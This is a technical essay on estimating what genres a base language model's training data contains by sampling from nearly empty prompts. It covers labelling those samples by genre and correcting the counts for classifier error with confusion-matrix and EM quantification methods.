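A quick way to inspect a model is to set the temperature to 0, supply an empty prompt, and read the output. Beren Millidge did this with OpenAI's models in *Fingerprinting LLMs with unconditioned distribution* (2023) and found that several supposedly different models gave the same output, which hinted that they shared training data or a base model.

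Millidge repeated the exercise with open models in 2024. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model produced a multiple-choice maths question. Mistral's base model produced a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Gemma printed start tokens endlessly. Millidge took the Llama 3 result as a sign that the model's developers had mixed a lot of exam-like material into its training data.

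The training corpus almost certainly contained some such material, since few ordinary web pages look like that question, but a sample drawn at temperature 0 doesn't show how much. Suppose 3% of documents open with the word "Question", and the other 97% open with thousands of different words, of which "The" is the most common at 2.5%. At temperature 0, the model would still start with "Question" every time.

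Always taking the most likely next token is also different from finding the most likely whole text, but that text would be no better a guide to the mix. A text's probability is its genre's share of the mix times its probability within that genre, which falls steeply with length. At 1.69 nats per token, a typical 60-token question has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰¹, and a typical 1,000-token article about e⁻¹⁶⁹⁰. If questions were a million times rarer than articles, that would lower a question's log-probability by only another 14 nats, so a typical question would still be far more likely than a typical article (own calculation).

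A search for the most likely text can find text that nobody would write. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) presents a search for high-likelihood outputs that excludes empty and repetitive ones in advance, because they can otherwise be the most likely. Gemma's endless start tokens look like an example of this problem, although Millidge suspected a faulty download or long runs of start tokens in the training data.

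The method also misses some of the data a model was trained on. JetMoE's developers say they put selected data into a late stage of training, but the model produced ordinary C code. A Mistral model fine-tuned on instructions, code and mathematics gave directions for building a birdhouse. The Tulsa list is therefore poor evidence that Mistral's corpus had few exam questions.

Millidge calls the approach an easy first pass and suggests going further by sampling many texts from the empty string "at increasingly high temperature". Sampling many texts is the right way to improve on it, but raising the temperature above 1 distorts the mix by giving extra weight to genres with varied openings, and it also produces a lot of nonsense.

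### Neutral prompts on a large scale

Kwon and Zou collected the largest set of nearly unprompted text. They wrote 36 neutral prompts in six styles, including conversational openers ("Anyway,"), invitations to reason ("Let's break this down."), phrases from academic writing, and bare punctuation marks. Each of 16 models generated 16,000 texts, 256,000 in all, of up to 4,096 tokens each at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. A language model labelled each text by topic, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% for which labelling failed or gave no known topic.

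The mix of topics differed a great deal between model families. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (27.1% and 24.6% respectively), 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama had the lowest share, and its texts leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

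These results don't measure how faithfully a base model reproduces its corpus, because all 16 models had been through assistant training and Kwon and Zou did not compare the output with any training corpus. GPT-OSS's tendency to produce code and mathematics could come from its pretraining data, from its later training, or partly from prompts like "Let's think step by step."

Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's, which makes the output more varied. When prompted for a metaphor about time, models with the template mostly produced rivers and weavers, while models without it also produced mirrors, architects and currencies. With the template, a neutral prompt usually gets a short reply asking what the user has in mind, and Mansour and Heckel likewise got greetings when they gave assistants a single token. But leaving out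 the template doesn't undo the chat training, and some of Kwon and Zou's texts still end in loops of thanks and offers of further help.

Kwon and Zou also found that the topics depended on the style of the prompt. Academic phrases such as "The findings demonstrate" led to much more medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openers, invitations to reason and bare punctuation. The choice of prompts within these styles made little difference. When the prompts were split at random into two halves with the same six styles, the average distance between the halves was 0.064, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. A different set of styles could give different shares.

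Luo and colleagues tested prompt style on base models with published recipes, so their results can be checked against known training mixtures. They generated text with six styles of prompt, corrected the classifier's counts for its known errors, and compared the estimated mixture with the recipe. The score is 100% minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and published shares, so a perfect estimate scores 100. Four of the styles give the following scores for three models:

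| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | LLaMA1-7B | Amber-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94 | 95 | 79 |
| Conversational | 85 | 86 | 92 |
| Expository | 23 | 91 | 92 |
| Coding | 23 | 67 | 37 |

Web pages make up 81% of OLMo-1B's recipe, and neutral prompts led to an estimate of 84%. A score of 23 is possible only if the estimate gave web pages 23% or less (own calculation), so a few words of explanatory prose at the start were enough to make the estimate miss most of the web text. The same style of prompt did little harm to the estimate for LLaMA1-7B, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

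Less neutral prompts seem to work better for Amber-13B. With neutral prompts, Luo and colleagues estimated that code was 42% of its training data, against 23% in the recipe. Conversational and expository prompts probably improved the score because their bias away from code offset this overestimate. Without the recipe, nobody could have known that the model needed steering away from code, so neutral prompts remain the better default. The start marker is better still if the model has learned it.

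### Repetitive text

Without a chat template, models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Kwon and Zou call a text degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurs five or more times in a row and the repeated part makes up at least 5% of the text. By this rule, 6.8% of their texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In over 96% of those cases the repetition continued to the end of the text, so Kwon and Zou kept only the part before it began.

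Keeping the clean part of a looping sample is much better than discarding the whole sample, because some genres are likely to loop more than others. If code is 30% of a model's output, and a fifth of code samples loop compared with 2% of other samples, discarding every looping sample would lower the measured share of code to 26% (own calculation).

Real documents also contain repetition, for example in song lyrics, tables and website menus, so the rule for shortening repetitive samples should apply to the corpus documents too. If the analyst shortens only the model's song lyrics, this may create a difference between the samples and the corpus that was not there before.

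Shorter samples avoid much of the problem. In the texts that looped, the repetition began on average after about 3,000 characters (roughly 740 tokens) for DeepSeek and 6,900 characters (roughly 1,730 tokens) for GPT-OSS. Truncation may also have made loops more common in these experiments, since it removes the unlikely tokens that could have broken them.

### Recommended settings

Long samples are useful mainly because they are easier to classify. When Mansour and Heckel sorted real documents by source, accuracy rose steadily up to 2,000 tokens, though it was surprisingly high even for short texts. But long samples break down more often and drift further from human text. Median document length ranges from 253 to 665 tokens across the seven web corpora they measured, so a limit of about 500 tokens covers many documents whole and the opening of the rest.

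For most base models, the following is a sensible starting point:

- **Start:** use the document marker if the model passes the test on document openings. If it fails, use first tokens from the training corpus where that corpus is available, and random tokens otherwise. Run a second method on a smaller batch to see how far the mix moves.
- **Prompts:** if neutral prompts are the only option, use several styles and report the mix for each one separately.
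- **Sampling:** set temperature 1 and top-p 1, and switch off any other truncation. Software often applies its own defaults, so set each value explicitly.
- **Length:** stop at the first end-of-document token or at 500 tokens. Keep samples that end early, including very short ones, because short documents are part of the mix.
- **Number:** draw about 10,000 samples. For a genre with a true share of 1%, the standard error is then 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the share itself (own calculation, assuming correct labels).
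- **Broken text:** cut loops where they begin and label what remains. Put samples with too little readable text into a category of their own, and keep them in the total. Treat the corpus documents in the same way.

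## Labelling samples and corpus documents by genre

To compare a model's samples with its corpus, the analyst needs to label every sample and a similar number of random corpus documents. The choice of labels limits which differences the comparison can find. For example, labels that cover only topic would miss a model that writes about sport as often as its corpus does but produces far too many "top ten" lists about it.

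### Kinds of label

Many corpora come with source labels, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and a classifier learns to predict them easily when the sources look different. Mansour and Heckel trained one on six sources, including code, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and it classified 98.25% of test texts correctly.

But a source label mainly records where the developers got a text and how they processed it. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from the same web archive and went through similar filters, yet a classifier picked the right one of the three 74.8% of the time. Two machine learning researchers told C4 from FineWeb with 63% accuracy, against 87% for a classifier. When Mansour and Heckel stripped out line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, a classifier trained on the result reached only 72%. So the first classifier had relied partly on formatting produced by text-extraction software,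 which has nothing to do with genre.

Topic labels describe a text's subject, and format labels describe its style, purpose and venue. Linguists use the term "register" for varieties of text that go with a particular situation, such as news reports, reviews or song lyrics. Researchers in language technology more often call these "genres" (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025, *Register Always Matters*). Format labels and register labels are the two systems worth considering for counting genres.

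### WebOrganizer's topics and formats

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool described in *Organize the Web* that gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They started from existing web directories, had a language model label some pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. For example, the model had trouble separating comment sections from discussion forums, so they merged the two. The definitions also settle borderline cases. A newspaper interview counts as a transcript, and a research paper about law counts as academic writing, not a legal notice.

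Wettig and colleagues produced the final labels with a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. They gave it the page, its web address, the definitions and five worked examples, and it output a letter from A to X. They shuffled the list of categories for every page so that its order would not consistently favour any category. They also kept the probabilities of all 24 letters, so a page can be labelled 70% blog and 30% review.

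Running such a large model on a whole corpus would be very expensive, so the researchers trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one. On test pages, it matched the large model's topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. Agreement on the worst format was 80.5%.

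These figures are too favourable because they leave out the 21% of pages where the large model was less than 75% sure of the format. They also measure agreement with another model, not with people. On the pages where it was at least 75% sure, the large model changed about 3% of its own format labels when the categories and examples were reordered.

The standard classifier uses the web address as well as the text, but a generated sample has no address. A version that uses only the text matched 88.9% of formats. The analyst should use that version for the corpus documents too, even where their addresses are available.

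Topic and format turn out to be nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information:

NMI(T; F) = 2 I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H is the entropy of a set of labels, and I is the mutual information, or how much knowing a page's topic reduces uncertainty about its format. The measure is 0 if topic and format are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It was about 0.10. Topic counts like Kwon and Zou's are therefore weak evidence of genre, since a text about programming could be a tutorial, a forum question or source code.

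Grouping documents with clustering software is a poor guide to genre, because the groups tend to follow topic more than format. A common method, which needs no genre definitions, turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and then gathers similar documents into clusters. A news report and a forum thread about interest rates tend to end up in the same cluster. When Wettig and colleagues used 24 clusters, the clusters had a normalised mutual information of 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format. Using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03.

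Researchers can also use WebOrganizer to see how quality filters change a corpus. The table gives the shares of some formats in a cleaned web crawl and in the parts that two popular filters keep. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours educational pages, and the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set of mostly chatbot conversations.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
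|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

A model that perfectly matched the DCLM selection it was trained on would seem to under-produce product pages by a factor of four if compared with the unfiltered crawl. The underlying shares appear to be measured in tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of samples.

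The list of formats describes web pages, so it has gaps for this purpose. Source code shares a category with technical documentation, and exam questions have no category. This would be a serious problem for OLMo 3, since both are common in its training data. It makes sense to add "source code" and "exam question or exercise" to the list and use a labeller that can assign them.

### Registers

Early work on web registers mostly used hand-picked sets of categories, which left out much of what is on the web. The Corpus of Online Registers of English was meant to cover all of it, with pages taken from the open web and labelled by people. *Register identification from the unrestricted open web* reports a best F1 score of 68% on this corpus. F1 combines precision (the share of pages given a label that belong in that category) and recall (the share of pages in a category that are given its label).

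Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues extended the approach to 72,504 documents in 16 languages, hand-labelled with 25 registers, in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (2024). Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues ran the resulting classifier on a web corpus of 8 trillion tokens in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). They report that the classifier's average F1 is 77% for the five languages it was trained on and 66% for eleven others.

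The two classifiers were tested differently, so these numbers don't show which is more accurate. The register classifier had to match human labels, including those for difficult pages, and could give a page several labels or none. WebOrganizer's 91.8% measures agreement with a model's labels on pages that were easy for that model. None of the work described here tests both on the same hand-labelled pages, so the choice should depend on the task. WebOrganizer's formats are more detailed and suit English samples, while the register classifier also handles other languages and has a label for machine-translated text.

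### A trained classifier or a prompted language model

Training a small classifier reduces the cost of labelling, but cost matters much less here. Ten thousand samples and ten thousand corpus documents are together a fifth of the 100,000 pages that Wettig and colleagues labelled with their largest model. An analyst can therefore prompt a strong language model directly, with a fixed list of categories that includes the new ones.

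A language model that labels texts by genre needs explicit instructions to ignore their subject. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) gives prompts in which the model first describes how two sets of examples differ in writing style, leaving aside topic and length. A stricter version forbids using topic and lists subjects to disregard, such as finance and religion.

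Another option is to let the model describe each text in its own words. This can reveal categories that nobody thought of, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge their own fixed list can't do. But free descriptions are hard to count, because the model may label the same kind of text "how-to guide", "tutorial" or "instructions", and somebody has to decide which labels to merge. Open-ended labelling of a few hundred samples and a few hundred corpus documents works well for finding out what the list should contain. The analyst should then finalize the list and use it to label everything again.

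A trained classifier is still a good choice for repeated measurements, such as comparing many checkpoints, because it takes little compute and always labels the same text the same way. Luo and colleagues tested several kinds. Their estimate for OLMo-1B scored 94 out of 100 with a small pretrained language model as the classifier, and 85 with a classifier that used only word frequencies. Training on 100 examples per category lowered the score to 73, while training on 1,000 gave a score of 96.

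### One labeller and one length limit

The analyst must use the same labeller for the samples and the corpus documents. If it makes the same errors on both, a model that matches its corpus will get a ratio of sample share to corpus share of 1 in every category, however poor the labeller is. If it makes different errors on each, it can create a gap where none exists. For example, suppose tutorials are 4% of both collections, and the labeller wrongly labels 1% of all other texts as tutorials. If it recognises 90% of the tutorials in the corpus but only 70% of those in the samples, the measured shares are 4.6% and 3.8%, and the ratio is 0.82 (own calculation).

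Using published labels for the corpus and a new labeller for the samples breaks this rule, as does giving the same labeller samples and documents of different lengths. When Mansour and Heckel tested how well a classifier could tell whether text came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, accuracy rose from 74.8% on single texts to 95.2% when they joined several texts from the same corpus to fill 2,048 tokens.

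Length can also change which label is right. A page with a short article and 80 comments counts as a comment section when the labeller reads all of it, but its first 500 tokens may look like a blog post. WebOrganizer's classifier reads up to 8,192 tokens. If it labelled whole corpus pages but only 500-token samples, the base model would seem to produce too few comment sections. Cutting the corpus documents to the samples' length prevents this, as long as both are measured with the same tokenizer.

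### Whether the labels carry over to generated text

A labeller trained on human writing may make different errors on a model's output. In the most encouraging test, by Mansour and Heckel, a classifier trained only on real documents did almost as well on text generated by three base models (89.15%) as on real text (89.76%).

This test was easier than labelling genres in one important respect, because each model had trained on a single corpus. Everything a model wrote therefore had the same correct label, and almost any text could contain the clues. For example, the extraction software for the DCLM corpus often put blank lines between sentences, and a generated text can still contain these blank lines after it has stopped making sense. Press releases and news articles differ much less visibly, and a model trained on both must also keep to one genre within a text.

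The evidence is less reassuring when the categories are similar. The classifier with 98.25% accuracy had six sources, including C4 and a broader web crawl, so it must have told those two apart nearly every time on real text. But in a related test on generated text, a classifier assigned some of a model's output to C4 even though the model had never trained on C4. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' score for LLaMA1-7B fell from 95 to 42 when they treated C4 and the broader crawl as separate categories.

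A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large relative rise in errors. On a test with only two corpora, Mansour and Heckel's classifier mislabelled 1.0% of real texts and 2.6% of texts from base models. For a genre with a true share of 1%, mislabelling an extra 1.6% of other texts as that genre would more than double its measured share (own calculation). Statistical correction can remove errors that are the same for corpus documents and model samples, but it can't remove the extra errors on model samples unless some of those samples are labelled.

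Generated text also differs from its corpus in detectable ways. Mansour and Heckel trained further classifiers to tell each of the three corpora from the output of the model trained on it, which were right about 89.6% of the time. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that simple linguistic features separate human from generated text in every register it covers, with an AUC above 0.9, so given one text of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly more than nine times in ten. These differences may not affect the genre labels, since a tutorial with slightly odd wording is still obviously a tutorial, but the analyst has to check this for each model.

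### Checking by hand

The check takes a few hundred texts from each side. The analyst cuts them to the same length, shuffles them together and hides where each came from. Two people then label them independently, using the same definitions as the labeller and without seeing its answers. Their agreement shows how clear the categories are. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

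where pₒ is the share of texts on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

After the two have settled their disagreements, the analyst compares the labeller's accuracy on samples with its accuracy on corpus documents. With 300 texts on each side and an accuracy of about 90%, the difference has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points (own calculation), so the check can reveal only drops of five points or more.

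*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example from a narrower task. Its classifiers, trained on human fiction in English and German, sort sentences by how they present space, such as a character crossing a room or a description of its atmosphere, with a separate category for sentences that have no spatial content. Two annotators labelled 600 sentences from stories by four language models and agreed on 79.2% of them (kappa 0.736). The classifiers matched the final labels 78.0% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

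The classifiers were less accurate on text from Mistral (72.0% in English and 62.7% in German) than on text from the other three models (77.3% to 85.3%). Mistral sometimes wrote malformed sentences, which the annotators put in the "no space" category. The classifiers had been trained only on well-formed prose and tended to give these sentences a spatial label. Base models sampled at temperature 1 will produce plenty of malformed text, so the same problem is likely when classifying their samples.

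Recall for "no space" was 59% in the generated text, compared with 90% and 93% for human text in the two languages. Part of this drop may come from how Rohrbacher and colleagues drew the sample. Their precision and recall figures imply exactly 120 sentences for each of the five labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. If half the sentences in the stories had the label "no space" and the other four labels were equally common, recall would be about 85% (own calculation).

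Drawing equal numbers per label is still sensible with 24 formats, because a random set of 300 texts would contain only about three from a genre with a 1% share. But the analyst then has to weight each text by how common its label is in the full collection before calculating recall or overall accuracy.

If the labeller does worse on samples, it helps to see which categories it confuses. Merging two formats that people also struggle to tell apart loses little information. If people can tell them apart easily, it is better to add some hand-labelled samples to the classifier's training data or prompt, and then repeat the check on new texts.

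### Mixed, truncated and unclassifiable texts

Many documents belong to more than one genre, and some belong to none. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) gives this as one reason people often disagree when they label web registers. In the English part of the HPLT corpus, Burchell and colleagues' classifier gave 23.6% of texts several main registers and 2.5% no register. The classifier counted a register as present when its probability was above 0.4, and a different threshold would change these figures.

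How mixed texts are counted can change a genre's share considerably. Myntti and colleagues found about 100 billion tokens of instructions in the HPLT corpus, and 70 billion tokens of text labelled as both instructions and informational description. A labeller that must choose one category will assign many such texts to one of the two, and may choose differently for samples and corpus documents. Averaging the labeller's probabilities avoids this forced choice. A text rated 60% tutorial and 40% encyclopedia article then adds 0.6 to the tutorial count and 0.4 to the encyclopedia count, and the shares still sum to one.

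A model sometimes drifts into another genre partway through a sample. To find out how often this happens, the analyst can label the first 200 tokens of each sample and corpus document separately and compare that label with the one for the full text. If the two labels differ more often in the samples than in the corpus, drift is affecting the count, and the labels for the openings are the better guide to the mix.

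WebOrganizer has a "Truncated" format for incomplete pages, such as articles behind a paywall. A labeller might also apply it to any text that stops at the 500-token limit. The prompt should explain that the analyst has shortened some texts, and that a text that merely stops early should be labelled by the genre of the part shown.

The labeller needs examples labelled as garbled text, or it will assign such text to a real genre, as Rohrbacher and colleagues' classifiers did. Corpora contain garbled text too. When Burchell and colleagues read random documents in 22 languages, about 10% on average looked unnatural to them. A model that sometimes produces keyword spam or leftover text from a website menu may therefore be reproducing its corpus correctly, and only garbled text beyond the corpus's share counts as the model's failure.

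## Correcting the counts for classifier error

Counting labels gives the wrong shares even when the labeller is good. Suppose 1% of a model's samples are recipes, and the labeller is right about 99% of recipes and 99% of everything else. It correctly labels recipes that make up 0.99% of the samples, but it also wrongly labels 1% of the other texts as recipes, which adds another 0.99%. The count comes to 1.98%, almost double the true share (own calculation).

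The two kinds of mistake cancel out at only one true share. If a labeller gives a label to 90% of the texts that deserve it and 20% of those that don't, the count is right only when the true share is two thirds. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows mathematically that plain counting is rarely unbiased. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the error tends to grow as the shares move away from those in the classifier's training data.

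Classifier error makes real gaps between the samples and the corpus look smaller than they are, even if the same labeller is used for both. For example, if a genre makes up 1% of the corpus and 2% of the samples, and the labeller recognises 95% of its texts but wrongly assigns 2% of other texts to it, the measured shares are 2.9% and 3.9%. A true ratio of 2 then appears as 1.3 (own calculation).

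### Solving for the true mix

The correction uses a confusion matrix C, which has a row for each true category and a column for each label. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the average probability the labeller gives to label j across texts in category i. If the labeller outputs a single label instead of probabilities, Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of those texts that get label j.

Let πᵢ be the true share of category i among the samples. The labeller's average output for label j is then

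p̄ⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ Cᵢⱼ, or in matrix form p̄ = Cᵀπ

The matrix is transposed because the sum runs down a column of C, over the true categories. The analyst measures p̄ on the samples and C on corpus documents whose categories are known, so π is the only unknown. Applying a matrix measured on corpus documents to generated text relies on the label-shift assumption.

With two categories, the solution is

π₁ = (p̄₁ − C₂₁) / (C₁₁ − C₂₁)

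Suppose the rows of C are (0.9, 0.1) for news and (0.2, 0.8) for forum threads, and the labeller marks 76% of the samples as news. The corrected share of news is (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. With that share, the labeller would correctly mark 72% of all samples as news (90% of 80%) and wrongly mark another 4% as news (20% of 20%), which adds up to the observed 76%.

With more categories, random variation in the samples can make some of the solved shares negative. Luo and colleagues therefore look for the shares that fit best among those that make sense:

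minimise Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢ Cᵢⱼ − p̄ⱼ)², with every πᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ πᵢ = 1

Their method, LLMSurgeon, has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on reference documents from known sources, then run it on held-out documents to measure C.
2. Generate text from the model with neutral prompts, run the same classifier on it, and average the predicted probabilities to get p̄.
3. Solve the constrained problem above for π.

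Solving for the shares instead of using p̄ directly raised the score by 0.9 to 1.7 points out of 100 on four general-purpose models. The gain was small because there were only six broad categories, which the classifier could mostly tell apart. That may also be why Mansour and Heckel came close to the known shares without correcting their counts. The correction should matter more with 24 web formats, some of which look alike.

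Forcing shares to be non-negative affects estimates for rare categories. If a genre's true share is 1% and the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the unconstrained estimate is negative 31% of the time. Setting negative estimates to zero raises the average estimate to 1.4% (own calculation, for one category considered alone). A reported zero may therefore mean only that the share was too small to measure. For LLaMA1-7B, Luo and colleagues estimated 0.07% for arXiv papers and 0.06% for Stack Exchange, but each makes up about 2.5% of the recipe. The difference between token and document shares could explain some of the gap for papers, which are long, but not for Stack Exchange posts, which are short.

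### Earlier versions of the correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, trace the two-category formula to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. In medicine it is usually called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper:

true share = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

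Sensitivity, the fraction of sick people who test positive, is C₁₁, and specificity, the fraction of healthy people who test negative, is 1 − C₂₁, so the formula is the same as the one above. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) applies it to text under the name "adjusted classify and count". It also applies a version that uses predicted probabilities, as LLMSurgeon does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the formula when a language model grades another model's answers.

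*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed an alternative to the confusion-matrix method, which was already standard. The alternative uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, with the category shares in the classifier's training data as the first estimate. For each new text, it multiplies the classifier's probability for each category by that category's current estimated share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to sum to one. It then averages these adjusted probabilities over all texts to get a new estimate of the shares, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

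For example, suppose half of the classifier's training data was tutorials, and the current estimate is that 80% of the samples are. If the classifier rated a text 60% likely to be a tutorial, the algorithm raises that probability to 86% (own calculation).

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer on two and the matrix method on the third. But they measured the confusion matrix on the classifier's own training data, where a classifier usually makes fewer errors than on new data. If a classifier is 87% accurate on new data but 97% accurate on its training data, the matrix method estimates a true share of 10% as 18.5% (own calculation). This could account for most of the matrix method's error in the artificial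 test and is a good reason to measure C on held-out documents.

Lipton, Wang and Smola independently rediscovered the matrix method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They proved that the estimate converges to the true shares even if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are unreliable, as long as label shift holds, the labelled data includes every category, and the matrix is invertible.

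EM usually gives more precise estimates than the matrix method, but it depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the texts rated 70% likely to be tutorials are tutorials. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the matrix method's lower precision to its coarse use of the classifier's output, which discards information about individual texts. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that maximum likelihood, which is what EM computes, beat matrix-based methods across several datasets once the probabilities had been recalibrated. It also proves that the function EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might.

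A prompted language model's stated probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the matrix method is the safer default for genre labels. If the analyst has enough labelled documents to recalibrate the probabilities, running EM as well is worthwhile.

### When two categories look alike

Now suppose the labeller can barely separate two categories, such as two similar web crawls, and the rows of C are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The corrected share of the first category is (p̄₁ − 0.45) / 0.10, so the correction multiplies any error in p̄₁ by ten. If the labeller gives the first label to 50% of the samples, the estimate is 50%, but if it gives that label to 51%, the estimate is 60%.

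With 2,000 samples and one label per sample, the observed share has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the corrected share has a standard error of about 11 points. With the news and forum matrix, the corrected share has a standard error of 1.4 points for the same number of samples. Reaching that precision for the two crawls would take about 134,000 samples, even if C were known perfectly (own calculations).

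Such a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the input cause large errors in the solution. With two categories, the correction multiplies errors by 1 / (C₁₁ − C₂₁), which is 1.4 for the first matrix and 10 for the second. With more categories, the correction can greatly amplify errors when the matrix's smallest singular value is near zero, as it is when one row is almost a weighted average of the others. If the labeller can't tell two categories apart at all, their rows are identical and many different mixes fit the observation equally well.

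A better labeller often helps, but no labeller can identify the right category proportions if different proportions would produce the same distribution of texts. According to *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025), the proportions are uniquely determined only if no category's distribution of texts is a weighted combination of the others'. A category called "web pages" fails this condition if it is just a blend of the news reports, forum threads and blogs that have their own categories.

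Merging similar categories works because their total is much easier to estimate than the split between them. Take two web crawls and code, with these rows:

| True category | Labelled crawl A | Labelled crawl B | Labelled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl A | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Crawl B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Code | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The correction multiplies an error in the observed share of code by only 1.06, and the two crawls together make up the rest. But it multiplies an error in the observed difference between the crawls by 12.5 (own calculations), which is why the scores of Luo and colleagues collapsed when they counted C4 and the broader crawl separately.

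They had the same difficulty with 87 programming languages, including C and C++, which are hard to tell apart. They estimated that StarCoder, the code model they tested, had no Java or JavaScript in its training data, but the actual shares are 13.0% and 9.7%. The uncorrected counts scored even lower overall, so the correction was not the main source of the errors.

Merging categories can also introduce a small bias. Suppose the labeller mistakes 3% of forum threads and 15% of comment sections for news, and the two are merged into one category. If the corpus has equal numbers of each, the merged category's row in the matrix shows a 9% error rate. If 80% of the model's samples in that category are comment sections, the real rate is 12.6% (own calculation). The best categories to merge are those the labeller confuses with each other but rarely with anything else.

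### When generated text breaks the assumption

The correction assumes that the labeller makes the same errors on generated text as on corpus documents, although the wording of the texts can differ. Vaz and colleagues prove that the method needs only a weaker form of label shift, in which the labeller's outputs within each category are distributed the same way in both collections.

Even this weaker form can fail. Suppose the labeller correctly labels 90% of real forum threads but only 75% of generated ones, and mislabels 5% of other texts as forum threads in both collections. Forum threads make up 20% of the corpus and 20% of the samples, so the true ratio is 1. The labeller labels 22% of the corpus and 19% of the samples as forum threads. The correction changes these figures to 20% and 16.5%, which moves the ratio further from its true value, from 0.86 to 0.82 (own calculation).

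Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found similar failures when a language model marks other models' answers as right or wrong. Fiedler measures the marker's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals C₁₁ − C₂₁ in the notation above. On biology questions, one marker had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. If an analyst uses error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another's, the correction multiplies any mismatch between the two models' error rates by 1/J. In one real comparison, this produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A classifier's error rates could differ in the same way between corpus documents and samples, although genre is usually easier to judge than the correctness of a biology answer.

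The most direct test is to measure the confusion matrix again on the samples that people labelled when checking the labeller. If 60 of 300 such samples are forum threads and the labeller recognises 45 of them (75%), compared with 90% of 300 labelled forum threads from the corpus, the drop is about two and a half standard errors (own calculation).

Another test needs no new labels. The analyst takes the labeller's probabilities on corpus documents of known genre and mixes them in the estimated proportions. If the assumption holds, the result should match the full spread of probabilities on the samples, as well as their average. A mismatch means something is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because different errors can produce the same spread.

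The method also fails if the samples contain a category that the matrix doesn't cover. Suppose a model's output is 72% news, 18% forum threads and 10% exam questions, but the matrix covers only news and forum threads. If the labeller labels 70% of the exam questions as news, it labels 75.4% of all samples as news. The correction then gives 79% news and 21% forum threads (own calculation). These shares sum to 100% and look reasonable. The equations also fit exactly, as they normally do when there are as many labels as categories, so a good fit doesn't show that the matrix covers every category.

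The same problem arises with garbled text, which may be rare in the corpus. The analyst can label some garbled samples by hand and use them to fill in the matrix row for garbled text. To find other missing categories, the analyst can check texts for which the labeller gives no category a high probability.

### Repairing the estimate with hand-labelled samples

If the labeller behaves differently on generated text, the analyst can measure its net error on the samples themselves. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. For one genre, the estimate is

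share = (average of f over all samples) + (average of y − f over the hand-labelled samples)

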